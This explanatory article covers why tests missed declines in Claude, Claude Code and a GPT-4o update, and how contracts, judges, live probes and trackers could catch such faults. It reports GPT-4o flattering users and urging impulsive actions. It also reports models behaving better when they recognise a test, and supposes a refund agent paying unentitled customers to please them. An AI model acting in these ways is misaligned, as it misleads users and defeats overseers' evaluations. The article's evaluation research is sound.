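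To find better test conversations, Li and colleagues also had a judge pick the moments where a good reply would matter most, then had a simulated user continue each conversation for three more turns. With 250 of these extended conversations, they predicted live results with an F1 of 79.8, against 77.6 for single replies in 5,000 conversations, and used a fifth as many scoring calls. However, they chose the settings using the same experiments that produced these scores, and they couldn't confirm in a broader comparison that the extra turns helped.

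Simulated users can't simply replace the live experiment either. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that randomly assigning real people makes a comparison valid by design, while a comparison based on a model's responses is valid only under certain assumptions. Those assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most.

Even a reliable prediction that users will return within six hours doesn't show whether the assistant helped them. They might return because it was helpful, or because it wasn't and they still have the problem. Li and colleagues therefore use the method to decide which changes to test first in live experiments, not which ones to release.

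A test may also predict one live result and not another. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared five sets of tests with live experiments on 20 candidate models for a coding assistant. Candidates that did worse on one of the tests tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed by programmers, with rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.62 in two groups of candidates. But the paper doesn't present any of the tests as a proven way to rank candidates overall. A team that wants to rely on a test would have to show separately that it predicts each live result the team cares about.

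## Declines in Claude and GPT-4o that tests missed

Some releases pass their tests and then disappoint users. Anthropic and OpenAI have described three such episodes in detail: server faults that degraded Claude in 2025, changes that weakened the coding agent Claude Code in 2026, and a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the companies' figures, but the accounts are unusually frank about what the tests had shown. Together they cover seven faults:

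| Fault | Live from | Fix or withdrawal | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 days |
| Claude produced stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude sometimes dropped its best next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | 9–18 days |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days |
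| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code had to keep its messages short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days |
| GPT-4o flattered users | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 days |

### Three server faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline in Claude to the software that serves it to users. Anthropic runs the same models on three kinds of chip and through several cloud platforms, and each combination can fail differently.

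The longest-lasting fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can reach many users because each user sends many messages; if 0.8% of requests had been misrouted at random, a user would have had a 30% chance of being affected after 45 messages. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it, and some users were affected much more than others.

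The second fault, a wrong setting on one group of servers, made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or make obvious syntax errors in code. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing that a new fix had made it unnecessary.

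Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and early releases to a small group. None of these showed the decline that users were reporting. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

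After fixing one model, Anthropic didn't immediately find the same fault in another. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an early notice that Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, until August 28. Those dates match the stray-character fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 until September 2.

Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment and developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test on a separate system can't detect misrouted live traffic.

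### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users complained again, though this time the servers were working properly. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) traces the problem to three changes in the software around the model. According to Fortune (2026), several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but also much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, but most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

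The second change was meant to save money by having Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete all but the latest piece of reasoning at every turn after that. The agent kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code,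 and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is a limited test of either model because it covers only one bug, which engineers had already located.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

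A fall of that size is easy to miss. If an agent succeeds in 80% of trials before a change and 77% after it, a team would need about 2,300 independent trials of each version to detect the drop by the standard set for the refund probe. Comparing the versions on identical tasks would reduce that number, but finding no regressions in a few hundred trials would still be weak evidence against a drop of three percentage points.

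Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also plans slower rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence, and wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

### A GPT-4o update that users liked

GPT-4o was a chat model, and its failure was in how it treated users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

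The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' vague concerns.

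The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

The A/B test was a weaker safeguard than it seemed. OpenAI's live comparisons use ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update was trained partly on the same kind of ratings. Training a model to win users' approval tends to raise its scores on measures of approval.

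This carries over to agents that companies judge by customer ratings. A refund agent could please customers by accepting whatever they say, and its satisfaction score might rise while it paid people who weren't entitled to the money. The shop could at least check its payment records, whereas a flattering chat reply leaves no false entry in a database. The harm wouldn't be on the same scale, because a refund desk has nothing close to the 500 million users or the many personal conversations.

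### Why good test results came before bad releases

The incidents have several causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

Test tasks can differ from real requests. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions and found that users typically take about four turns, writing a new prompt after each stretch of the agent's work. A benchmark usually gives the agent one prompt and waits for the result, so it can't reveal a bug that starts after an hour's break. Tests can also miss improvements. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, single-prompt coding tests at Qodo, a code-review company, missed Opus 4.5's gains on longer tasks.

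The tested system can also differ from the one customers use. Anthropic's staff often ran a version of Claude Code built for trying out new features, and an experiment on their own servers made the memory bug harder to reproduce.

A serving fault may affect only some users. In the 2025 incident, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that tested Claude through Google would almost certainly have missed the fault, even while some of Anthropic's direct customers were getting worse responses.

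GPT-4o became more sycophantic, but no grader measured sycophancy. More trials of the existing tests would only have given OpenAI more precise measurements of other qualities.

Capable agents also hide small faults by recovering from them. Anthropic gives this as one reason its evaluations missed the server problems. Suppose a fault adds a 1% chance of a mistake to each of an agent's 20 steps, and the agent recovers from nine mistakes in ten:

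- runs with at least one extra mistake = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%
- runs that fail because of one = 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

The success rate falls by at most two percentage points, although nearly a fifth of users now see the agent make and fix an extra mistake. Counting retries, steps and tokens would show the problem sooner than counting successes.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Neither company attributes any of the seven faults to this. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. In some experiments, models broke fewer rules when they believed they were being tested. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of such remarks is only a rough guide to how often this happens.

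For a company, the risk is greatest when testing rules the agent might be inclined to break, and smaller when testing plain competence. Live probes run on the real system, but they can still look like tests. A customer who returns a broken $5 item every hour would seem odd to any agent that can see the order history. To check for this, the shop could send the same request from a realistic account and from an obviously artificial one. If the agent behaves better for the artificial customer, the other test results are probably too favourable.

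### What would have caught each fault

Neither company reports a comparison of contracts, judges and probes on these faults, so the answers below are estimates:

| Fault | Contract | Judge | Live probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Yes, by comparing each request with its server | Unlikely | Only slowly |
| Stray characters | Yes, by checking every reply | Yes, but code is cheaper | Depends on how many replies were affected |
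| Dropped words | Yes, inside the serving software | Unlikely | Perhaps, under real load |
| Less reasoning | No, the change was deliberate | Perhaps, comparing answers side by side | Token counts sooner than pass rates |
| Lost reasoning | Yes, by checking what Claude Code sends | Perhaps, on long sessions | Daily, if the probe waits an hour |
| Short messages | No | Perhaps | Within days, if it runs every few minutes |
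| Flattery | No | Yes, if asked about it | Once before each release |

Frequent probing would have been a poor way to find the misrouted requests. If a fault affects a share s of requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent runs is:

chance of meeting the fault = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 0.8%, a probe that makes one request needs 373 runs for a 95% chance of being misrouted at least once. That takes 31 hours at one run every five minutes, or more than two weeks at one an hour. Noticing the fault takes longer because the probe sometimes fails anyway. Suppose it normally passes 95% of the time and every misrouted run fails. The pass rate then drops to about 94.2%, and the team needs roughly 5,300 runs to detect that drop by the method used for the refund probe. That takes 18 days at one run every five minutes, or seven months at one an hour. Many misrouted runs probably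 succeeded, so the real delay would be longer.

At the 16% peak, the same method gives 21 runs, which would take less than two hours at one every five minutes. So a continuous test would have caught the sharp decline in late August, but probably not the three weeks before it. Code that compared each request's length with the type of server handling it could have flagged the first error on August 5. Only Anthropic could have run that check, because customers can't see which server handles their requests.

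A contract can also cover the dropped words by requiring that the most probable word always be among the candidates, whatever shortcut the software uses. An engineer can check this by comparing the shortcut's answer with an exact calculation on a sample of live requests. The requests have to be live because the fault depended on how many the servers were processing together.

The design of a probe matters far more than its frequency for catching the lost-reasoning bug. A probe that opens a new session every five minutes would never trigger the bug, but one that waits an hour, sends three messages and checks whether the third request still contains the reasoning from the first could find it in a single run. The probe would have to cover more than the command-line version, because the unrelated experiment suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

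The limit on message length was in effect for only four days. If it lowered a probe's pass rate from 95% to 92%, the team would need about 380 runs to detect the drop. That would take 32 hours at one run every five minutes, or 16 days at one an hour. The pass rate might not have dropped for a probe that makes a simple refund request, because the answers are short anyway.

Testing for sycophancy doesn't need a schedule of that kind, because the update changed the whole model at once. A tester could describe the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and have a judge note whether the model tells both people they are right. If someone had thought to test for this before the release, a few hundred such pairs would probably have been enough to show a marked change.

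### Daily tracking by outsiders

Some users don't trust companies to report their own declines, and a few have built trackers. The best documented is LiveNerf, an open-source project that has run the same 78 questions through Claude Code every day since September 24, 2026. It belongs to one person, but the raw results are public and the threshold for declaring a change was set in advance. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports no detectable decline. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten.

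The tracker can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more over ten days. When NinjaHawk deliberately lowered the effort from high to medium, accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a standard error of 3.9, which could easily be chance, but the model wrote 26% fewer tokens. Even replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 produced no clear change in accuracy. Token counts would therefore be a better way to detect an unannounced cut in reasoning, though a fall could also mean that the model had become more efficient.

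Opus 5.5 tried each of 2,336 candidate questions four times and got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. Scores on such questions barely change when a model declines slightly, so NinjaHawk kept questions that the model sometimes missed. A later review of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Selecting for mixed results brings in flawed questions as well as difficult ones, because both can produce them.

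LiveNerf also fixes the version and settings of Claude Code, so any change in the score must come from the model or its servers. It would therefore probably have missed all three faults of spring 2026, which were in Claude Code itself. A tracker that always installs the latest version could catch them, but its scores alone wouldn't show which part had changed. Running both kinds of tracker would separate changes in Claude Code from changes in the model or its servers.

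An older tracker, from the company MarginLab, tests Claude Code on coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Earlier in 2026 it showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, according to qwesr123's forum post *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. On April 6, when two of the three faults were live, it rated performance "Nominal", as StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. If its tasks run without long breaks, they could not have triggered the memory bug, and the lower effort may have had too small an effect to register.

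Careless tracking can also make a model appear to decline when it hasn't. VentureBeat describes a widely shared claim that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test for invented facts. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%.

### Complaints and records of real use

Users found most of these faults before tests detected them. They do things no tester thought of, such as leaving a session idle over lunch. Anthropic credits people who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the 2026 fixes possible.

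However, complaints are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. According to Anthropic's guide, few users send feedback, those who do aren't typical, and they rarely explain what failed. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of misrouted ones. In a million conversations with 0.8% misrouted, the total rises from 10,000 to 10,320, an increase that extra traffic on a busy weekend could hide. If the company also records which kind of server handled each conversation, it would find 400 complaints among the 8,000 misrouted conversations instead of the expected 80. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and breaking complaints down by server type is one way to do so.

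Detailed logs can show a change in behaviour even when nobody complains. VentureBeat reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that since February the agent had been reasoning less, stopping early more often and editing code before studying it. She published her analysis on April 2, five days before Anthropic restored the higher effort.

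The analysis doesn't match Anthropic's account neatly, because the first of the three changes came in March. Anthropic disputed her main conclusion. It said that a February update had only hidden the model's reasoning, which may have distorted her estimates of how much the model reasoned. The counts of edits and early stops should be more reliable, since they don't depend on seeing the reasoning.

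But you can't tell from the logs whether an early edit was a mistake. Anthropic's guide lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" among the strengths of monitoring live systems, and a lack of ground truth for grading among its weaknesses. These are consistent because a log records that the agent refunded $64 but not whether the customer was owed that amount.

Unlike a probe, live traffic has no known right answer, so a team has to work one out afterwards. It can have people check a random sample of conversations against the payment and delivery records, then use the results to correct a judge that scores the rest. Privacy rules may limit this. Anthropic's controls restrict engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, which slowed the 2025 investigation. A company with such rules can still count errors, tokens and repeated requests without reading conversations,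 and ask users for permission when it needs to see more.
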